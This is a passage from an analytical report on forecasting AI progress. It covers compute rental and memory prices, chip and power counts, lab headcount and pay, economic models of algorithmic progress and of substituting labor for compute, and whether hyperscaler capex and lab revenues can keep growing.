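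The third row may be the most realistic of the higher-price cases. SemiAnalysis reports that AI labs mostly rent large clusters on four-to-five-year contracts, so a rise in market rents affects a lab's new capacity long before its existing capacity. But new capacity can cost far more than 30% extra. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX has agreed to rent 110,000 chips (about 280,000 H100e) to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than double OpenAI's average for 2025. If OpenAI paid that rate for all its new chips, its average fleet would be about 2.2 million H100e, the same as in the second row.

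### Better chips

Over several years, price-performance has improved fairly steadily. Epoch AI's estimates of chip prices show by how much:

| Nvidia chip | First shipped | Approximate price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | June 2020 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 |
| H100 | Late 2022 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| B200, in a GB200 system | Late 2024 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $15,000 |

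Each new chip cost more than the last, but the price of an H100e fell by about 60%. Compute per dollar therefore grew by about 24% a year, close to the 30% that Epoch AI gives as the historical rate for AI chips.

This helps to explain how the world's stock of compute could triple in 2025 while hyperscaler capex grew by only about 70%. Part of the gap arises because compute stock is a running total, while capex is annual spending. Capex is better compared with new compute, which grew 2.7-fold. Capex growth of 1.7-fold and a 30% gain in price-performance multiply to 2.2-fold growth in new compute. The rest could come from companies spending a larger share of their capex on AI servers, a shift Dean had projected for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

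Peak speed may understate the improvement. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who used only H100-equivalents would therefore underestimate growth in the number of AI agents the world could run.

### Higher prices

Rising rental prices have worked against these gains since late 2025. SemiAnalysis found that the one-year H100 contract price rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand grew faster than supply, although most of the industry had expected rents to fall as newer chips arrived. In the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 정 (2026) writes that by September an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the index of Ornn, a compute trading platform, up 22% in a month. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices for Nvidia chips by 17–21% from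 October 1, according to *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体.

A forecaster cannot combine these numbers into one series, because they measure different things. In mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). This 29% gap is as large as the price rise in the worked example. SemiAnalysis explains that cloud companies tend to keep their posted prices unchanged for long periods and then change them abruptly, while most rentals are made under private contracts.

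Changes in the mix of chips also complicate the conversion. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median advertised price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. But the group includes chips as different as the B200 and the RTX 5090, a gaming card, and the listings change every month, so some of the rise probably reflects more powerful chips. On Ornn's index, a B200 cost $6.75 an hour in September, twice as much as an H100, but it does about 2.3 times the work, so each unit of compute was around 10% cheaper.

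Memory is the clearest case of money buying less than it seems to. AI servers need fast working memory (DRAM), a stacked form of it that sits beside the AI chip (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM), and flash storage. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), published in August by a market research firm, expects contract prices for server DRAM to rise by about 270% in 2026, after a 64% rise in the second half of 2025. It expects memory to take 47% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capex grows by 50%. With 2026 capex set at 100, the figures are:

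| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capex | 100 | 150 |
| Memory | 47 | 102 |
| Everything else | 53 | 48 |

On this forecast, spending on processors, networks, buildings and everything else falls by 9% in a year when total capex rises by 50%. If the price-performance of these items improved by 30%, the money spent on them would still buy about 18% more than in 2026. Applying the same 30% to all capex would suggest a 95% increase.

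Memory's growing share reflects larger quantities as well as higher prices. TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to rise by 27% in 2027. Memory spending in the table grows by a factor of about 2.2, so if the cloud companies' purchases grew in line with supply, prices would have to rise by roughly 70%. The extra memory is useful, especially for running large models, but it doesn't add to peak speed. TrendForce says companies might also respond to high prices by putting less memory in each system, which would let them afford more chips.

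The 68% share for memory may well be too high. In October TrendForce forecast that nine cloud companies would spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027 and that all the servers made that year would be worth a little over $1 trillion, according to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. At 68% of $1.5 trillion, memory would also cost about $1 trillion, as much as all the servers, which is hard to believe unless the companies buy a great deal of memory separately. The direction of the forecast seems more reliable than the exact share.

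In October, TrendForce also raised its forecast for capex growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%. It attributed the change mainly to higher server prices, component shortages that push up quotes, and suppliers who demand payment in advance. None of these increases the number of chips, and prepayments also lengthen the delay between spending and working compute. A forecaster who took the revision as a sign of more compute and predicted an earlier timeline would have misread it.

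Earlier in the year, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) had similarly attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion in capex to rising component costs. Without that $25 billion, Microsoft's capex would have grown by about 100% instead of 130%.

Timelines that assume a steady fall in prices are exposed to this risk. In April 2025, Dean forecast that the total cost of an H100e would fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $15,000 in 2027, when he expected the world to spend $1 trillion on AI data centers. That would buy about 67 million H100e at $15,000 each, or 40 million if the cost stayed at $25,000.

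### Why there is no standard price index

Economists usually separate price from quantity by dividing spending by a price index, as they do when they adjust wages for inflation. No standard index exists for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues explain that labs buy both compute and labor, and that compute prices fall quickly while wages do not. A suitable index would weight each price by its share of the budget:

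growth in research inputs = growth in spending − Σ (budget share × growth in price)

The labs don't publish those shares, and the weights matter a great deal. Take a lab that doubles its budget, spends two-thirds of it on compute and one-third on staff, and raises pay by 10%. If compute becomes 30% more cost-effective, the doubled budget buys about 2.3 times the research inputs. If compute becomes 30% dearer, it buys about 1.6 times. (Both results use logarithmic growth rates.)

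Even the compute part is difficult to price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes separate hourly indexes for the A100, H100 and B200, which combine quotes from many markets with surveys of contract prices. Following one chip keeps quality constant but leaves out the saving from switching to a better chip. An H100 index can therefore go up while a lab replacing its H100s pays less for each FLOP. Laptops and phones, which labs do not use to train models, would dominate a general index of computer prices.

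### Counting the hardware itself

Physical counts avoid some of these problems, since a chip has the same peak speed whatever its buyer paid. The main ones are chips shipped, electrical power, and data centers that outsiders can see.

Chip counts depend partly on revenue data. Nvidia rarely publishes unit sales, so Epoch AI mostly divides the company's revenue by an estimated price per chip, and an error in the price causes an error in the count. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disclosed figures that can be used to check these estimates. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (mainly the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which were 8% too high and 15% too low. Converting chip counts into compute also requires weighting the chips by speed.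 Broadcom shipped 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled because the newer ones are more powerful.

Power gives a better check on a single lab's compute. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Converting power into compute requires knowing the mix of chips, because a megawatt can run about 690 H100s or enough GB200s to equal 1,210 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate from power for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, close to a separate estimate of 1.64 million from OpenAI's cloud spending. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more because the spending method requires guessing how fast the bill was rising within each year. However, OpenAI may have counted cooling and other overheads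 as well as computing equipment, in which case the true figures could be up to 30% lower than the estimates from power.

The same method can test the 2026 scenarios against power forecasts. Some outside analysts expected OpenAI to reach 5–6 gigawatts by the end of that year. If all the new capacity were GB200s, its fleet would be 5.5–6.7 million H100e, well above the 2.7–4.3 million in the rows of the table where prices are unchanged or higher. Either OpenAI is paying less for its new chips than market rents suggest, or it is spending more than $50 billion, or the power forecasts are too high.

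Large data centers are also hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* listed more than 500 AI systems from public data, and Epoch AI now tracks the largest sites with satellite images and building permits, which reveal capacity still under construction. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Site data can also test a price assumption. The data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100e and cost around $35 billion. That is $50,000 per H100e, including buildings and power equipment, twice the total cost Dean forecast for 2025.

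The amount of compute added so far suggests that higher prices have slowed its growth less than the rental indexes alone would imply. Epoch AI finds that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. Most of the memory price rises that TrendForce expects for 2027 are also still to come.

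## Counting talent and research effort

AI companies also spend money on people. The same chips can yield more progress at a lab with better researchers. Research effort is harder to measure than compute because researchers differ in ability and labs disclose little about what each researcher does.

### What forecasters count

Papers and doctorates are the easiest to count because both are public. Papers were a reasonable guide to research activity when labs published most of their findings. Frontier labs now keep much of their best work secret, so a lab can do more research while publishing less. The number of new doctorates reflects choices students made years earlier, and most graduates never work at a frontier lab.

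Job advertisements give earlier information, because companies usually advertise posts before filling them. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI. But advertised posts may go unfilled, and a lab that wants a famous researcher from a rival will probably approach that person directly.

Most forecasters therefore use headcount, though headcounts are not quite comparable between labs. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of company statements and press reports, is meant to count full-time permanent staff. For Google, it covers only the main AI division, whose support staff may belong to other parts of the company, while OpenAI's figure includes support staff. Labs also differ in how much work they outsource. The figures also arrive late. To calculate revenue per employee, Epoch AI had to assume that Anthropic and OpenAI had kept hiring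 at their average rate of the previous six months, which would hide any recent slowdown.

The best data again come from Anthropic's stock-market filing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, or roughly 2.7-fold a year. Figures for the other labs are weaker. An undated ranking by DataCentreNews UK includes counts for Google DeepMind and xAI. It probably dates from 2025, since it lists only 1,300 employees for Anthropic. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates growth rates for DeepMind and OpenAI.

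| Lab | Employees | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 5,300 (September 2026) | 2.7× |
| Google DeepMind | About 6,000 (probably 2025) | 1.4× |
| OpenAI | Sources differ by a factor of two | 1.7–2× |
| xAI | About 900 (probably 2025) | No estimate |

Since the end of 2023, market research firms have put OpenAI's headcount about twice as high as press reports do. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers. The press reports imply that headcount grows 1.7-fold a year, and the market research figures imply that it doubles.

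Staff numbers have grown more slowly than compute budgets, so compute per employee is rising. Epoch AI finds that compute spending is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Research staff have probably grown even more slowly. Epoch AI found that over about a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. If a lab's headcount triples while researchers fall from 50% to 40% of its staff, the number of researchers grows only 2.4-fold.

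A lab can also increase its headcount by hiring from another lab, which doesn't add any researchers to the industry. For example, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists a prominent researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Such a move may still speed up progress, for instance if the researcher knows how to avoid a mistake that OpenAI was about to make.

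Headcount also doesn't reflect how good each researcher is. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest recording seniority and using salaries, compute budgets or completed goals to estimate how much performance varies. They acknowledge that one person's contribution to joint work is hard to isolate, and that a breakthrough may follow a long unproductive spell.

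### Pay that rises without adding researchers

Spending on staff can rise much faster than the amount of research they do. In 2025 Meta recruited for its new Superintelligence Labs by bidding for researchers at rival companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That sum would rent about 5,700 H100s for a year at $2 an hour, but a signing bonus just moves one person from one lab to another. Very high pay may eventually draw more people into the field, but training them takes years.

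Pay at OpenAI was also high that year. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that the company's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 employees, mostly in salaries and share awards.

Anthropic's accounts make it possible to roughly separate growth in staff numbers from growth in cost per person. EconoTimes reports that personnel costs reached $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, 5.9 times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's filing links the increase to headcount, but headcount grew only 5.6-fold in the 21 months from the end of 2024, so the cost per person must have risen too. If staff grew at a steady 2.7-fold a year, the cost per person roughly doubled. Stock-based pay accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase and cash pay for $510 million. A forecaster who used personnel spending to measure research labor would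 have overstated its growth by a factor of about two.

The cost per person also depends on the date of the headcount. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts it at more than $100,000 per month. Dividing the first half's costs by September's headcount gives about $99,000, while dividing them by the roughly 3,200 employees that steady growth implies for the end of March gives about $160,000.

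### From research effort to better algorithms

To use a count of researchers in a forecast, one needs a rule that relates research effort to algorithmic progress. The standard rule comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* adapts it to AI:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · (E^(1−α) · L^α)^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the others are:

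- A is the state of algorithms, or how many times further a unit of training compute goes than in a base year. dA/dt is the speed at which A increases.
- E is experimental compute and L is research labor.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labor. A 1% rise in L raises combined research effort by about α%.
- λ is the return to effort. If it is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's work.
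- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is positive, so each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, g_A:

g_A ∝ A^(−β) · (E^(1−α) · L^α)^λ

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time shows how this growth rate changes. Here g_E and g_L are the growth rates of experimental compute and labor:

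d(ln g_A)/dt = λ · [(1−α) · g_E + α · g_L] − β · g_A

Growing inputs speed progress up, while the increasing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. If the inputs grow at constant rates, g_A rises whenever it is low and falls whenever it is high, until the right-hand side is zero. The long-run growth rate is therefore:

g_A = (λ/β) · [(1−α) · g_E + α · g_L]

All of these rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. At the recent growth rate of inputs, g_A moves halfway to its long-run value within months.

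In this model, long-run progress depends on how fast the inputs grow, whatever their size. A lab with 5,000 researchers and a fixed stock of chips would keep finding improvements, but at a falling percentage rate.

A worked example needs values for λ/β and α. Cunningham and colleagues put λ/β at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. A lab that divides its budget well will have nothing to gain by moving a dollar from chips to salaries or back, and in that case labor's share of the budget equals α. So take α as one-third:

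| What happens every year | Long-run growth in A |
|---|---|
| Labor doubles, experimental compute stays flat | 2^(1/3) = 1.26× a year |
| Experimental compute doubles, labor stays flat | 2^(2/3) = 1.59× a year |
| Both double | 2× a year |

A one-time increase has a smaller effect. Suppose algorithms are improving threefold a year and a lab doubles its research staff once, on top of its usual hiring. Progress speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate, which leaves algorithms 26% better than they would have been, a lead of about two and a half months. Doubling experimental compute once gives a lead of about five months.

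*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leaves labor out of its main model. An appendix shows that this omission makes no difference if labor and compute grow at similar rates. The omission matters when those rates diverge, as they would if a lab ran short of chips but kept hiring.

### Can researchers replace compute?

The formula above takes α as fixed, however scarce compute becomes relative to labor. Economists often use a more general formula for research effort, F:

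F = [(1−α) · E^((σ−1)/σ) + α · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula reduces to the one above. If σ is more than 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and more labor can keep raising research effort without limit. If σ is less than 1 they are complements, and a shortage of compute eventually makes extra labor almost useless. The table shows how much research effort rises when labor grows and compute does not, with labor starting at a third of the budget:

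| | Labor × 2 | Labor × 10 | Labor × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.20× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| Standard formula (σ = 1) | 1.26× | 2.2× | 10× |
| Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | 1.30× | 3.2× | about 170× |

The choice of σ matters little for ordinary hiring but a great deal if AI systems can do researchers' work, because a lab could then multiply its labor a thousandfold with little change in its experimental compute.

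People who think labor can substitute for compute argue that more thought leads to better-chosen experiments, and that researchers can try ideas on small models and extrapolate. Those who expect a compute bottleneck reply that someone must eventually test an idea at close to full scale, which takes a lot of compute however clever the idea is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements and acknowledges that experimental compute could be a bottleneck, but does not model it.

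Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier labs. They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on how a lab responds to prices. If researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a lab that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per researcher. With w as the wage and r as the price of compute, the equation is:

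ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

This gave σ = 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which the useful input is the number of near-frontier-scale experiments a lab can run, measured as its research compute divided by the training compute of its models. This version gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

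The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, while frontier models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The data aren't enough to determine which price matters to researchers.

The data are also poor. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true one was constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The near-frontier version is especially vulnerable, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates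 that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

Even the finding of strong substitution depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labor and compute mild complements. The near-frontier estimate stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

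Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive and propose better tests. In the most direct test, a lab would give its teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though a lab could save money by varying AI labor instead of human labor. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

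The managers' answers would indicate σ. Under the standard formula, the gain from doubling both labor and compute equals the gain from doubling labor multiplied by the gain from doubling compute. If the managers expect more than that from doubling both, the inputs are complements. But few managers could guess precisely enough to show the difference. If doubling both inputs doubles progress, the separate gains multiply to 1.8 for the complements in the table and 2.1 for the substitutes. Asking about tenfold increases would be better because the differences are larger. If a tenfold increase in both inputs brings ten times the progress, the separate gains multiply to about 3.6 for complements and 20 for substitutes.

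### When AI does the research

Headcount is a measure of research labor only as long as people do the research. Whitfill and Wu write labor as the sum of human researchers and AI systems able to replace them:

L = human researchers + (A × inference compute) ÷ (compute needed to run one AI researcher)

With this definition, a lab can increase its research labor by renting chips or improving its algorithms, without hiring anyone.

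Labs use AI systems heavily, though the systems don't yet fully replace researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. In October Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. OpenAI's figures, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, show that the share of research compute used for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months, doubling about every 27 days.

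It is much less clear how much this has increased research output. Cunningham and colleagues cite surveys in which technical workers estimated their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times and Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4 times. Self-reports are unreliable. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments because research has other bottlenecks.

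Automation could raise or lower a lab's headcount. Chan and colleagues note that a lab may need fewer researchers as AI takes over their tasks, but may hire more if each remaining researcher becomes more valuable. A fall in headcount could therefore mean that AI is doing more of the research or that the lab is short of money.

As an alternative, Chan and colleagues propose compute's share of research spending:

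compute share = R&D compute costs ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Compute's share of R&D spending should rise as AI takes over work from people. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 give a rough idea of its present level. If two-thirds of the $8.9 billion compute bill and half of the personnel costs were for R&D, compute's share was 79%, leaving aside other expenses. If all the personnel costs were for R&D instead, it was 65%.

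Prices can change compute's share of research spending without any change in automation. If a lab spends $80 million on research compute and $20 million on researchers, a 30% rise in chip rents raises compute's share from 80% to 84%, with the same chips and the same people. If pay doubles instead, as pay per employee roughly did at Anthropic, the share falls to 67%. Larger training runs would also raise the share. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend also tracking how labs divide their compute, especially how much they use to run models internally. Comparing that amount with the compute used to serve customers helps distinguish automation from business growth.

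Another option is to measure the growth of all research inputs together, including AI labor. Cunningham and colleagues do this without a price index by weighting each input's growth by its share of spending:

growth in research effort = Σ (share of R&D spending × growth in the input)

Suppose researchers and experimental compute both triple in a year while inference compute for research grows 100-fold. The growth in total effort then depends on the share of R&D spending that goes to this inference, which is unknown. If the share is 1%, effort grows about 3.1-fold, barely more than it would have without AI. If it is 20%, effort grows about sixfold.

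## Projecting spending and finding where it must slow

To project AI spending to 2030, forecasters usually fit an exponential trend to past spending and extend it. They then look for the point where a shortage of cash, revenue, building capacity or economic output would slow that growth.

### Fitting the trend

If spending S grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line:

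ln S(t) = a + g·t

Here t is time in years, a sets the starting level and g is the logarithmic growth rate, so yearly growth is e^g − 1. The standard way to fit a and g is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared distances between the line and the data. Epoch AI fitted such a line to the quarterly cash capex of the five hyperscalers from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 and found growth of about 70% a year, or g ≈ 0.53.

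The result depends on which quarters the forecaster includes. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, gives Alphabet's capex for five quarters together with the growth over the year before, which is enough to work out nine quarters. Four fitting windows give these results:

| Quarters in the fit | Growth per year | Implied capex in the third quarter of 2028 |
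|---|---|---|
| All nine, from the third quarter of 2024 | 102% | $210 billion |
| Last five | 123% | $255 billion |
| Last three | 107% | $221 billion |
| Last two | 71% | $150 billion |

Each projection starts from the $51.4 billion that Alphabet spent in the third quarter of 2026. After two years, the highest projection is 70% above the lowest.

A short window picks up a change of pace early, but also noise, such as a delivery that slips from one quarter to the next. A long window smooths out the noise but may include a period that will not repeat. Nvidia's AI sales, for example, jumped more than fourfold in 2023 and then slowed to about 70% growth a year, so a fit that includes 2023 projects a one-time jump into the future. Fitting several windows and reporting the spread is safer, though the spread still leaves out the chance that the trend ends.

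### When capex overtakes cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in from customers after paying its bills. Free cash flow is what remains after capex. While free cash flow is positive, a company can pay for its data centers itself. Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year, far more slowly than their capex. The time until the two lines cross is:

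years to crossing = ln(operating cash flow ÷ capex) ÷ (g of capex − g of cash flow)

With Epoch AI's growth rates, the divisor is about 0.32. If capex is already 90% of cash flow, the two will be equal in four months. Epoch AI projected from its fit that capex would reach cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow fit at different dates moved the projected date between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonal swings delayed it by about a quarter.

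The companies' accounts show that the lines did cross. The table lists each company's third-quarter free cash flow beside the crossing date that Epoch AI's trends implied. Oracle's figures come from *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), and most of the others come from a Chinese news report, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trends |
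|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | First quarter of 2027 |
| Oracle (quarter to August) | −$5.4 billion | Already crossed |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |
| All five | −$31.5 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |

*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that over the first nine months of 2026 the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex and generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow. Capex had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. The nine-month deficit of $14 billion is smaller than the third quarter's, so capex probably stayed below cash flow in the first half and overtook it in the third quarter, as the trend implied.

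This was an easy test, since the crossing came only two quarters after Epoch AI's data ended. The dates for single companies were less accurate. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter, three quarters earlier than projected, and Meta's turned negative a year earlier than projected. One-off items can greatly affect a single quarter. In the third quarter, Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and put $3.2 billion into inventory, much of it probably AI chips for sale. Without those two items, its free cash flow would have been close to zero.

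The result also depends on the period measured. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft still had a combined $62 billion of free cash flow over the twelve months to September, though Fitzgerald notes that they had $209 billion a year earlier.

### Filling the gap

A company with negative free cash flow can keep building, but someone else has to supply the money. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter, more than four times its shortfall. It will probably need the rest of that money soon, because its plan for 2026 implies capex of $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. Microsoft still covers its capex, but in October it sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar issue since 2017.

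Ehsan reports that the five companies also cut their share buybacks from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion a year later. That freed $68 billion, but they have few buybacks left to cut.

Oracle has less room to borrow. It owes $125 billion and has a lower credit rating than its main rivals, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026). It has turned instead to its customers, some of whom pay in advance while others bring their own hardware. 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of Oracle's call with analysts, reports that the company plans capex of $90–95 billion this fiscal year but a net cash outlay of no more than $70 billion. A forecaster who tracks Oracle's capex will miss the chips that customers bring.

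To see how much outside money the trend would need, suppose that the five companies' capex and operating cash flow both come to $750 billion in 2026, which is roughly right, and then grow at Epoch AI's rates:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, growing 70% a year | $750 billion | $1,275 billion | $2,170 billion | $3,680 billion |
| Operating cash flow, growing 23% a year | $750 billion | $920 billion | $1,130 billion | $1,400 billion |
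| Money needed from outside | 0 | $350 billion | $1,030 billion | $2,290 billion |

Companies with good credit could plausibly raise $350 billion in a year, but raising more than $2 trillion would be much harder. If investors will fund only a fixed share of capex, whatever that share is, capex cannot grow faster than operating cash flow for long, so borrowing delays the slowdown but does not prevent it.

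Investors have begun to react. Meta's shares fell 7% in a day after it reported negative free cash flow, although it had over $82 billion in cash and securities. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12%. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) concludes that the AI boom now depends on investors' continued goodwill. 王 reports that the credit rating agency S&P Global expects the five hyperscalers and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

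The weak point in this projection is the 23% growth in cash flow. Epoch AI extended the past trend without modeling what the new data centers will earn, and if they earn a lot, cash flow will grow faster. The evidence so far is mixed. Amazon (2026) reports that its operating cash flow grew 29% over the past year. But 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026) reports that the combined operating cash flow of the four largest spenders rose only 10.4% in the third quarter, while their capex more than doubled.

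### What the labs must earn

Much of this capacity will go to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the hyperscalers' returns depend on whether those two labs can pay for it. OpenAI expected its data center capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an example.

The cost of that plan can be estimated from what OpenAI pays per gigawatt. In 2025 it spent $16 billion and used about 1.1 gigawatts on average, or $14 billion per gigawatt. It plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, and forecasts put it at 5–6 gigawatts by December, which implies about $15 billion per gigawatt. At $14.5 billion per gigawatt, growing from 5.5 to 12 gigawatts during 2027 would cost about $120 billion that year, and spending would reach an annual rate of about $175 billion by December.

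OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in October 2026. It planned to spend about the same amount on compute that year, before salaries and other costs, so it must be running at a loss and relying on investors. If OpenAI spent 58% of its revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, a $120 billion compute bill in 2027 would require about $207 billion of revenue that year, roughly four times the October rate.

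Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of about $17 billion. But its compute costs have been growing faster than its revenue. They were around $3 billion in the first quarter, $6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third. Between the second and third quarters, compute costs grew by about 65% and revenue by a little over a third, so compute rose from 48% to 58% of revenue. If that share kept growing by a fifth every quarter, compute would cost more than Anthropic's revenue by the second quarter of 2027.

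Two quarters is a very short period to fit a trend to, and Anthropic's revenue has already surprised forecasters once. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was near $45 billion in May. Third-quarter revenue works out to about $68 billion a year, which means growth was still very fast but slower than in the spring. Anthropic also has well over $100 billion of unspent funding, which could cover several quarters of heavy losses. The labs' revenue therefore looks unlikely to force a slowdown in early 2027, but OpenAI's plan for the end of that year requires either much higher sales or another very large funding round.

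### Build times

Money also takes longer to turn into compute as projects get bigger. Epoch AI estimates the lead time, from planning a project to using the result, at different levels of investment by a single lab:

| What the lab has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
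| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI argues that this slows spending because investors are unsure of the returns. They pay for a tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next, rather than paying for a thousandfold increase at once, so longer lead times delay each decision.

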